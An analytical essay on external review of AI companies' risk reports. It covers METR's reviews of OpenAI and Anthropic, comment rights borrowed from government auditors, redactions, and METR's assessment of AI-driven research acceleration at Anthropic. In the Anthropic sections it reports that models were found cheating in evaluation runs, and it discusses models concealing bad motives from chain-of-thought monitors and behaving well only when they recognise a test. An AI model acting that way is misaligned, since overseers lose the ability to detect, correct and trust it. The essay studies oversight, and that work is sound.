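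METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed, which was fairly generous about the plots. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight, and neither document explains the difference. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven. OpenAI seems to have taken METR's priorities seriously, at least when METR asked for more work rather than more disclosure.

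The missing criteria are a bigger problem than one item in seventeen suggests. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability, but readers can't check this without knowing which test scores would count as High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI replied that it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. In a Registered Report, the journal holds the plan and can see whether the authors changed the criteria afterwards. When a company registers its thresholds only internally, readers have to trust that it didn't change them. As a compromise, METR suggested that companies give concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before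 running the tests.

OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account of the review, and it asked for one deletion. METR had described differences between the earlier draft and the published paper while discussing OpenAI's response to the request for criteria, the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential, so METR removed the passage. METR says this did not change its conclusions. Comparing a draft with the final text is the most direct way to see what a review achieved, and is the method the *Annals of Internal Medicine* study used, but the outsiders who had seen both versions could not describe the difference.

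### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began its reviews of Anthropic later in the process, when Anthropic had finished most of its tests and written up an argument. These reviews show more clearly what changed between versions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. It could also talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early model version. METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions as well and found them reasonable on balance.

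METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which Anthropic's monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out, so a chain of thought with no sign of bad intentions becomes much weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

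This is probably the best catch in any of the published reviews. Anthropic had the fact wrong, so careful reading would not have revealed the error. METR found it by asking a specific question and then asking again. The method has limits. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4.

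An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 and 3. The earlier count overstates how much the two sides disagreed at first, and the drop understates how much Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the final list were new. They still disagreed mainly about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a bad motive might be simple enough for the model to act on by something like instinct, without writing it down. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, and behave well only because it was being tested. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model wasn't very capable.

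*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* states that the Anthropic team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. The team thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait for consensus.

METR raised two major objections in its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might miss serious problems, since the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on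 its own.

Anthropic received METR's draft review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals could come only from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that the report did not make clear what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR also moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

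Both major objections remained after the revision, and METR was still uncertain about whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. This is roughly what one would expect from six days of revision, since Anthropic could fix a gap in an argument by rewriting it but would have needed new experiments to set a better upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended its review of the original.

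In its May 2026 review of the section on automated research, METR found problems with the design of the staff survey, besides the miscounted answer. The lowest estimate employees could choose for whether Opus 4.6 might soon replace an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. The survey's title also described it as a test for a specific danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. METR doubted that staff could judge such things well in any case, because experienced programmers in its own earlier trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

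METR also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose the direction of the research, so showing that a model can't replace researchers entirely does not show that the risk is low.

METR expected two changes in response, a correction to the count and the addition of the word "modest" before the improvements to the model's tools that employees had been asked to imagine in the survey. Neither change addresses the survey's design. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion without the evidence that emerged after the model's release.

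The gpt-oss review led OpenAI to change its experiments, while the reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly led Anthropic to change its text. This difference may only reflect what each company was willing to do, and four reviews are very few. But it is what the research on Registered Reports would predict, and it suggests that a company wanting better evidence should show reviewers the plan for its next staff survey before sending out the survey.

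### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic was not required to seek the 2026 reviews under its current rules. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has been in force since 8 July. It requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

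A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, called this condition "a very high bar". Waiting for it is also somewhat perverse, because Anthropic would already have decided whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs outside review.

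According to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review since April 2026. The Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

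The policy is better on who reviews and what they may say. Reviewers need expertise in how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and, apart from confidential information, may publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. But the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for them. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of sending it to its board and the trust, and commits only to try to work towards finishing the outside review first.

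It is unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The rule on outside review depends on which models a report covers, so Anthropic could argue that the filing does not trigger it. This may matter little while Anthropic gives a METR team employee-like access, but the policy does not require Anthropic to keep doing so.

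### How well the journal comparison holds

A journal reviewer usually reads a finished manuscript without the raw data, stays anonymous, and can get the paper rejected. METR, by contrast, saw unpublished evidence, could question the staff, signed its reviews, and had no power to stop a release. We therefore can't use the experiments on journals to estimate what share of errors METR catches.

The extra access gives reviewers a large advantage. Neither the mistake about training pressure nor the miscounted survey answer was visible in the published text, so a journal-style reviewer could not have caught them. METR also noticed in May that the evidence did not support the conclusion, the kind of flaw that two thirds of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reviewers missed. Nobody knows how many errors METR overlooked, but there was at least one, because Anthropic itself had to point out the faults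 in its covert sabotage experiment. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, a company could plant a few in a draft risk report, tell a third party where they are, and count how many the reviewers find.

Signing reviews probably matters less than one might think. Evidence for this comes from the 1998 *BMJ* trial and from *Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999), which found that telling reviewers that the authors would learn their names did not affect the quality of their reviews but made more of them decline to review. Journal reviewers rarely depend on the author's goodwill, though, while an AI evaluator who upsets a company might lose access to its models and could not rely on anonymity for protection. A public signature also puts the evaluator's reputation at stake, which may counter the pressure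 to please the company.

The effect of METR's inability to stop a release is harder to assess. Researchers answer journal reviewers' points partly because they want their papers accepted. Anthropic had less need to answer METR's, but it still revised its reports, presumably because METR was going to publish any remaining objections. The prospect of published objections gives a company a good reason to fix what is easy to fix. We do not know whether it would make a company delay a profitable model, because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews.

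### What evaluators can do in the time they get

*What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998) found that reviews improved as reviewers spent more time on them, up to about three hours. Evaluating an AI model takes far longer, because evaluators often have to build tests, run them and work out whether the model was cheating or holding back.

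In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing durations that companies and evaluators have published. The blogger used Claude for the research and checked only some of the entries by hand. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
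| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close. METR got access four weeks before release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. The table can't establish a trend, because it leaves out the many models with no published duration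 and the evaluators were doing different jobs.

Short deadlines affect what evaluators can conclude as well as how thorough they are. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release, and a second version two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long, and gave no formal assessment. This was honest, but it left the public without Apollo's verdict on the model. Evaluators who do give a verdict after a few days will mostly have run existing tests, which may not suit whatever is new about the model.

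METR had much longer to review Anthropic's arguments. The 2025 review took 69 days from the first draft to publication. In 2026, METR took 21 days to prepare its review of the sabotage report for Anthropic's pre-publication check, and 52 days to prepare its review of the section on automated research. It could take this long because the models were already on sale. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and METR began reviewing the sabotage report on 11 February. Anthropic's policy now asks outside reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a risk report, less time than two of these three reviews took.

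A deadline for the company can also limit a review. OpenAI ruled out any recommendation about gpt-oss that would take it more than 14 business days to carry out. This ensured that it could act on METR's advice before release, but it also meant that METR's recommendations could not cover a flaw in the experiments if fixing it would take two months.

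## The right of the audited party to comment

A company usually reads an outside evaluator's criticism before the public does. Government auditors have dealt with the same situation for decades. They let the audited body read and dispute the draft, then publish their own conclusions. The rules that make this work mostly cover deadlines and appendices, and AI evaluators could copy nearly all of them.

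### A GAO report from draft to release

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In December 2023 it published a report on how federal agencies use AI, with recommendations for 19 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues guidance to the others. GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) describes how agencies can respond to a report before its release.

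After finishing its analysis, GAO meets the agency at an "exit conference" to confirm that the key facts are current, correct and complete. It may give the agency a written statement of facts and discuss preliminary conclusions, but it does not provide the conclusions in writing. Checking the facts first is sensible, because officials will probably correct a figure more honestly if they don't yet know how the report will use it.

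GAO then sends the agency the draft, normally as a read-only file, with a deadline for comments. It generally allows 7 to 30 days, depending on how soon Congress needs the report and how much GAO and the agency have already discussed. If GAO is concerned about a leak, it can ask officials to read the draft in front of its staff and return every copy.

U.S. law mostly limits the time agencies have to comment on GAO's draft reports. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* section (31 U.S.C. 718) guarantees 30 days only in audits of the main bank regulators. Other agencies can get more than 30 days only by showing that they need the time and that it is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not delay a report because an agency hasn't commented. Congress added these limits in 1980.

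GAO expects each agency to give a single position on the findings, with reasons for any disagreement. The agency normally sends a formal letter, which GAO prints in an appendix, and may also send technical comments, which GAO does not print. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, part of the standards that US government auditors follow, defines technical comments as points of fact or editing. Technical comments can't address methodology, findings, conclusions or recommendations, so an agency that thinks GAO used the wrong method has to say so in comments that GAO will report.

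The same standards require auditors to evaluate any comments that conflict with the draft. If the comments are valid and the evidence supports them, the auditors change the report. If not, they explain in the report why they disagree. The latest edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

Ten agencies agreed with the recommendations GAO made to them in its 2023 report, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. OMB accepted one recommendation but disputed another because it had recently taken action. GAO maintained that its recommendations were warranted and published both positions. OMB may have been right, and readers could look up what it had done.

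Sometimes an agency doesn't respond. GAO sent OMB a draft of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which criticised gaps in OMB's guidance on privacy. OMB "did not provide comments", and GAO recorded that in the report, released on 26 March.

If GAO makes a significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, the U.S. Code requires the final report to state the change and the reason for it. The members of Congress who requested the report can also ask for the draft while the agency has it. By contrast, OpenAI's confidentiality rules in the gpt-oss review required METR to delete its comparison of the draft paper with the published one.

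Two exceptions matter for AI. The first is that GAO does not ask for comments when early disclosure could compromise the work or put individuals at risk. An evaluator investigating whether a company had hidden test results, perhaps on a tip from an employee, would have the same reason not to send the company a draft. The second is that GAO accepts the agency's decision about which information is classified, although GAO's *Report Content* requires auditors to describe the nature of anything sensitive they leave out.

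After the report is released, the head of the agency must also tell Congress and GAO what the agency has done about the recommendations. PolicyRisk's *Agency Reports*, a summary of the relevant law, gives the deadline as 180 days. This requirement is useful because an agency can easily agree with an auditor without acting on the recommendations.

### Agreeing the facts in Britain

Before the UK's National Audit Office publishes a report on whether a department spent money well, it tries to get the department to agree on the facts, not just comment on the draft. By convention, it shares one draft with the finance director and another with the accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The National Audit Office (2024) described this process when it refused a request to release its drafts of a report on government compensation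 schemes.

The convention exists mainly to help the Committee of Public Accounts, the group of MPs who question officials about these reports. Lord McIntosh, a minister, told the House of Lords that the convention saves the committee from arbitrating over disputed facts (Hansard, 2000). The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the audit office, alone decides the conclusions and recommendations.

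Formally, the department has no veto. If the two sides can't agree, the department can ask for the report to record the disagreement and the reasons for it. But HM Treasury's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), a guide for officials, shows how a department might influence a report without a veto. It advises officials to check drafts for "factual accuracy, completeness and balance". Unlike accuracy, which evidence can settle, balance is a matter of judgement. The guide also advises officials to learn the emerging findings before the auditors start drafting, and to object to recommendations they consider impractical. It also discusses what to do if a department fails to "negotiate" reasonable changes.

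The guide also says that disagreement is very rare, because the committee, the government and the media all think it undermines the system. An agency's disagreement is an ordinary entry in a GAO report, but in Britain disagreement embarrasses both sides, so an auditor might well give up a harsh phrase to get the accounting officer's signature.

Critics in the Lords raised this problem in 2000. Lord Bruce of Donington said that the line between fact and opinion was often unclear in practice, and that nobody should interfere with the Comptroller's report. Lord Saatchi asked whether the audit office could disclose when and how ministers had altered its reports. Lord McIntosh replied that the reports already explained any disagreements. This did not address Lord Saatchi's concern, since any softening would be in the changes the auditor had accepted.

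The National Audit Office has a reasonable case for keeping drafts private. Drafts may contain errors, and they do not represent the Comptroller's conclusions. If departments, and outsiders who have no duty to help, expected drafts to become public, they would volunteer less evidence. The office has legal rights of access, but says that enforcing them more often would cause delay and raise costs. It could still publish a short list of significant changes to a draft, as GAO must.

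It is hard to say how much softening happens. In *Ministers 'pressured' spending watchdog to tone down criticisms* (Grice, 2003), sources at the Audit Commission, a separate body that oversaw the auditing of English and Welsh councils, said the government had pressed the commission to alter some drafts. The government had also asked it to rewrite its ratings of the 150 largest councils, and the commission had refused. So departments do apply pressure and auditors can resist it, but newspapers are less likely to hear about cases where the pressure worked.

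A 2011 dispute over aircraft carriers shows that departments had come to expect to approve audit reports before publication. The audit office published a report expressing deep concern about the carrier programme's value for money, and the most senior official at the Ministry of Defence criticised it for publishing without her approval. According to Accountancy Age's *NAO slammed for failing to check report with MOD*, the office had accepted amendments until the evening before and lacked only a final letter agreeing the text. The office had to publish in time for a committee hearing. Without that deadline, the department could have kept withholding the letter.

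### Audit firms and credit ratings

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its rules give a firm 30 days to respond to a draft inspection report, unless the board allows longer. The board may then revise the draft, inspect further or leave the draft unchanged. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the board to attach the firm's response, with confidential material removed, to the final report.

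So far this resembles GAO's procedure, but the act also keeps part of the report secret. The board publishes criticism of a firm's quality-control system (the procedures meant to keep all of its audits sound) only if the firm fails to fix the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the faults. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but it harms investors, who rely on a firm's audits without knowing that the regulator found its controls inadequate. Even when a firm doesn't fix the faults, the criticisms come out late. In October 2011, the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had completed in May 2008.

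A similar bargain could suit some AI findings better than others. If an evaluator finds a way to steal a model, it makes sense to wait to publish until the company has fixed the vulnerability. If the evaluator finds that a model already on sale is more dangerous than the company says, delaying publication for a year would leave users exposed, even if the company promised to do better next time.

Credit rating agencies in the European Union work to a much tighter schedule. Before an agency publishes a rating of how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, it must tell the borrower the main grounds for the rating so that the borrower can point out factual errors. The EU's 2009 regulation on rating agencies required at least 12 hours' notice. A 2013 amendment changed this to at least a full working day, with notice given during the borrower's working hours. The notice period is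 short partly because anyone who knows about a rating in advance could trade on it.

The borrower can only point out errors, and the agency decides what to do about them. The agency must also disclose whether it amended the rating after showing it to the borrower, so readers learn of any change even though they don't see the argument behind it.

A few hours of review can be enough to catch a large arithmetic error. In August 2011 the rating agency Standard & Poor's showed the US Treasury a draft announcement that it was downgrading the country's debt, and within hours the Treasury found a $2 trillion error in the agency's projections. Standard & Poor's corrected the figures, changed part of its reasoning and announced the downgrade that evening. The Treasury thought the error discredited the decision, but the agency disagreed.

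### Maxwellisation and the cost of delay

British public inquiries often warn people whom they plan to criticise and let them respond before publication. This practice is called Maxwellisation after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the early 1970s over a government investigation of his company Pergamon Press. Maxwell lost in the Court of Appeal in 1974, but inquiries became more careful. The Inquiry Rules 2006 require inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005 to send a person a warning letter and give them a "reasonable opportunity" to respond before making any explicit or significant criticism of them.

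There is a good case for letting officials comment before a report names them. A named official can lose a career over a sentence, and may be the only person who knows why they made a decision. An AI company, by contrast, can publish its own reply on the day the report comes out, and many more people may read the reply than the report. An individual employee whom an evaluator planned to name would have a stronger claim to a warning than the company.

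The Iraq Inquiry made the practice notorious. The government set it up in 2009, under Sir John Chilcot, to examine Britain's part in the Iraq war. It held its last public hearings in February 2011. In August 2015, Chilcot was still waiting for the last responses from people the inquiry had warned of criticism, and bereaved families were threatening legal action over the delay. The report came out on 6 July 2016, more than five years after the hearings ended.

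Maxwellisation caused only part of that delay. Until 2014 the inquiry was also arguing with the government about which secret records it could publish, including Tony Blair's communications with George W. Bush. But the 2006 rules did not bind this inquiry, so it could have set a firm deadline for responses and written its report without the late ones.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had complained about a slow report into the failure of the bank HBOS, commissioned barristers to review the practice of showing people draft criticisms. Their review, published in November 2016, concluded that the law requires inquiries to be fair but does not always require this step. Someone who has already been questioned about a criticism at a hearing may have had a fair chance to answer it. GAO similarly considers earlier discussions when it sets a deadline for comments. An evaluator who has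 spent weeks questioning a company's staff could reasonably do the same.

Delay is the main drawback of all these comment rights, because a party that can't win the argument can still benefit from the delay. Delay is especially harmful in AI, where findings go out of date quickly. A 30-day comment period is normal for a federal agency, but it is longer than the three weeks METR spent testing GPT-5.

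An evaluator reporting before a release could handle factual corrections separately from arguments. It could give the company a day or two to correct factual errors, then publish, and add the company's longer reply when it arrives. There is a precedent for adding replies later. *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the SBA in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration, includes a notice inviting businesses and nonprofits named in it to submit written responses that clarify or add context. Such a reply doesn't delay publication, but it comes too late to stop an error from reaching the first readers.

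A deadline also needs a consequence. GAO's works because GAO can publish without the agency's comments. OpenAI's power to request a delay from its embedded evaluators would be less of a worry if every request came with a date after which the evaluator would publish regardless. (Delay doesn't always come from the audited party, either. The members of Congress who request a GAO report can ask GAO to hold back its public release for up to 30 days.)

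### What keeps comment from becoming control

Four features help to separate correcting a report from controlling it: a fixed deadline, a limit to factual matters, publication of the comments, and the author's final say over the text. None of the five systems has all four.

| System | Time to respond | What comments may cover | What readers see | Who decides the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Usually 7 to 30 days | Anything | The agency's position and GAO's answer, but not technical comments | GAO |
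| UK National Audit Office | No fixed period in the Treasury's guide | Accuracy, completeness and balance | Disagreements that remain | Comptroller and Auditor General |
| PCAOB | 30 days, unless extended | Anything | The firm's response, without confidential material | The board, but repaired quality-control faults stay private |
| EU credit ratings | At least a full working day | Factual errors | Whether the agency amended the rating | The rating agency |
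| Maxwellisation | A "reasonable opportunity" | The planned criticism | Usually nothing | The inquiry |

The only feature these comment procedures all share is that the author has the final say. The other features would be worth little without it, because a company with a veto can ignore a deadline for comments and refuse to let its own objections be published.

Publishing a company's comments partly removes the need to limit them to facts, because readers can see which arguments the author accepted. When comments are private, the limit matters a great deal, since a company could otherwise keep objecting until a conclusion was weakened, without anyone outside knowing. GAO handles this well by reporting substantive objections but not minor corrections. The British system seems the weakest here, since a department can argue privately about balance and the public learns only about the disagreements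 that remain unsettled.

### A dispute over an AI test

Suppose an evaluator tests a company's new model on 100 hacking tasks. Much of the work is elicitation, which means choosing instructions, tools and a number of attempts that bring out the model's full ability. The evaluator allows ten attempts at each task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model solves 62. The evaluator sends the company a draft report and asks for a reply within five working days.

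The company complains that three of the solved tasks were broken because the answer was in a file that the model could open, and it attaches the logs. It also argues that ten attempts are too many, because a real attacker might be caught after the first failure and the model solves only about a third of the tasks on a single attempt.

Under GAO's rules, the complaint about the broken tasks would be a technical comment. The evaluator checks the logs, finds that the company is right and removes the three tasks, which leaves 59 solved out of 97. The score falls only from 62% to 61%, but the report still records the correction and the reason for it.

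The complaint about the number of attempts concerns methodology, so the company puts it in a letter, which the evaluator prints in full. In the body of the report, the evaluator answers that attackers can often practise on their own copy of a program, where nobody notices their failures. It therefore keeps the ten-attempt score as the headline. But it accepts that the single-attempt score is informative, so it calculates that score from its own data and prints the two side by side.

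Readers can now choose the score that fits their situation. A bank that locks out intruders after one failed attempt might care more about the lower score, while a company whose software anyone can download should worry about the higher one. If the model's developer had only had the right to correct facts, it could not have raised the second complaint, and the report might have left out a useful score.

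If the company had missed the deadline, the evaluator would have published the original figure of 62 and stated that the company had not replied. The report would then have contained an error that the company could have corrected, so the company had a good reason to answer on time.

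## Redaction and what readers can still check

Readers usually get more information when a company comments on an outsider's report, but redactions leave them to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. METR read the five passages that Anthropic cut from its own sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and thought the public had lost little. But in November 2026 Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and a committee of British MPs is now trying to see that evidence.

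### Who makes the cuts

The company almost always decides what to remove, whoever wrote the document. If the company wrote it, the company prepares a public version and may let an outsider compare it with the full text. For example, METR received drafts of both versions of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, so it could see exactly what the public version would leave out. If an outsider wrote the document, the company reads the draft and tells the author what to remove.

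Companies usually justify redactions on grounds of trade secrets, the security of their systems, and public safety, which covers details that could help someone cause harm. An evaluator can object, but under METR's terms at Anthropic the company makes the final decision on what to cut. Objecting in public also carries some risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the November report, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

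Readers may get a footnote explaining each redaction, or only a general note at the top of the document. If the company never included the information, there is no redaction to mark, so readers get no notice.

### METR's four criteria

In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, which it had also used in 2025:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much. Anthropic made five redactions and marked each with a footnote.
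- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the public reasons. Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the labels, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk. It did think Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost.
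- **Materiality:** whether the redactions mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. METR said the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions, and it marked the places where private evidence had informed its opinions.

Materiality is probably the most useful of these to readers, because they mostly want to know whether a passage they can't see would change their minds. Balance is harder for METR to judge, because it has to estimate how much disclosure would harm a company whose business it knows mainly from outside.

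The criteria don't cover omissions. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information it shared privately with METR. One was that the covert sabotage experiment had methodological problems, which affected a published score. For its May review of the section on automated research, METR worked partly from a separate nonpublic document containing some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. A company could use such a document to avoid redactions, which would make its report look more open than a heavily redacted one, though there is no sign that Anthropic did this.

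### The acceleration assessment

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. Regulators and the public have good reason to want to know this, because if AI helps build better AI, the next model may arrive before anyone has properly understood the last one.

METR's staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts their time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free access to its models, which they used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

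Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

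Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic had no finding to redact. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Unlike much real work, a well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

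The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

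Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree among themselves. One named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. (A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.)

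### What Anthropic removed

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the unredacted report on 22 October, two weeks before publication. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quoted Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

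METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden, but said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in that table or in the text. The table below lists the published evidence alongside what is missing.

| Question | What readers can see | What is missing |
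|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Index scores, including those of unreleased models, and the range of estimates | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power) |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | METR's guess of about 80%, its reasons and some staff opinions | Figures for individual stages of training |
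| What might slow it down? | METR's conclusion that it found no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks METR examined |
| What will happen next? | Staff reports of "signs of life" in AI doing important training work by itself | Forecasts for future models |

Readers can check the speed estimate reasonably well. They can see the trend, question the assumptions and notice that a much smaller acceleration would also fit the benchmark data. The conclusion about bottlenecks is much harder to check, because readers who suspect that METR overlooked one can't see which ones it considered in detail or why it dismissed them. This conclusion may be the most important finding in the report, since the risk could grow quickly if nothing is likely to slow the acceleration down.

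Mowshowitz thinks the public argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that METR is implying the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is about as wide as the range from the benchmark data alone. The ranges measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the redacted evidence did not settle the number. Readers lose more from redaction when the evidence is this ambiguous, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

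Even so, outsiders could learn a good deal from the redacted report. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, which one could argue from the released models alone. Mowshowitz says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The dates when most employees got access to each model also helped, because an internal model can speed up research long before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

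Specialists learned something too. Mowshowitz was not surprised, but he had not expected so many others, including METR, to be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

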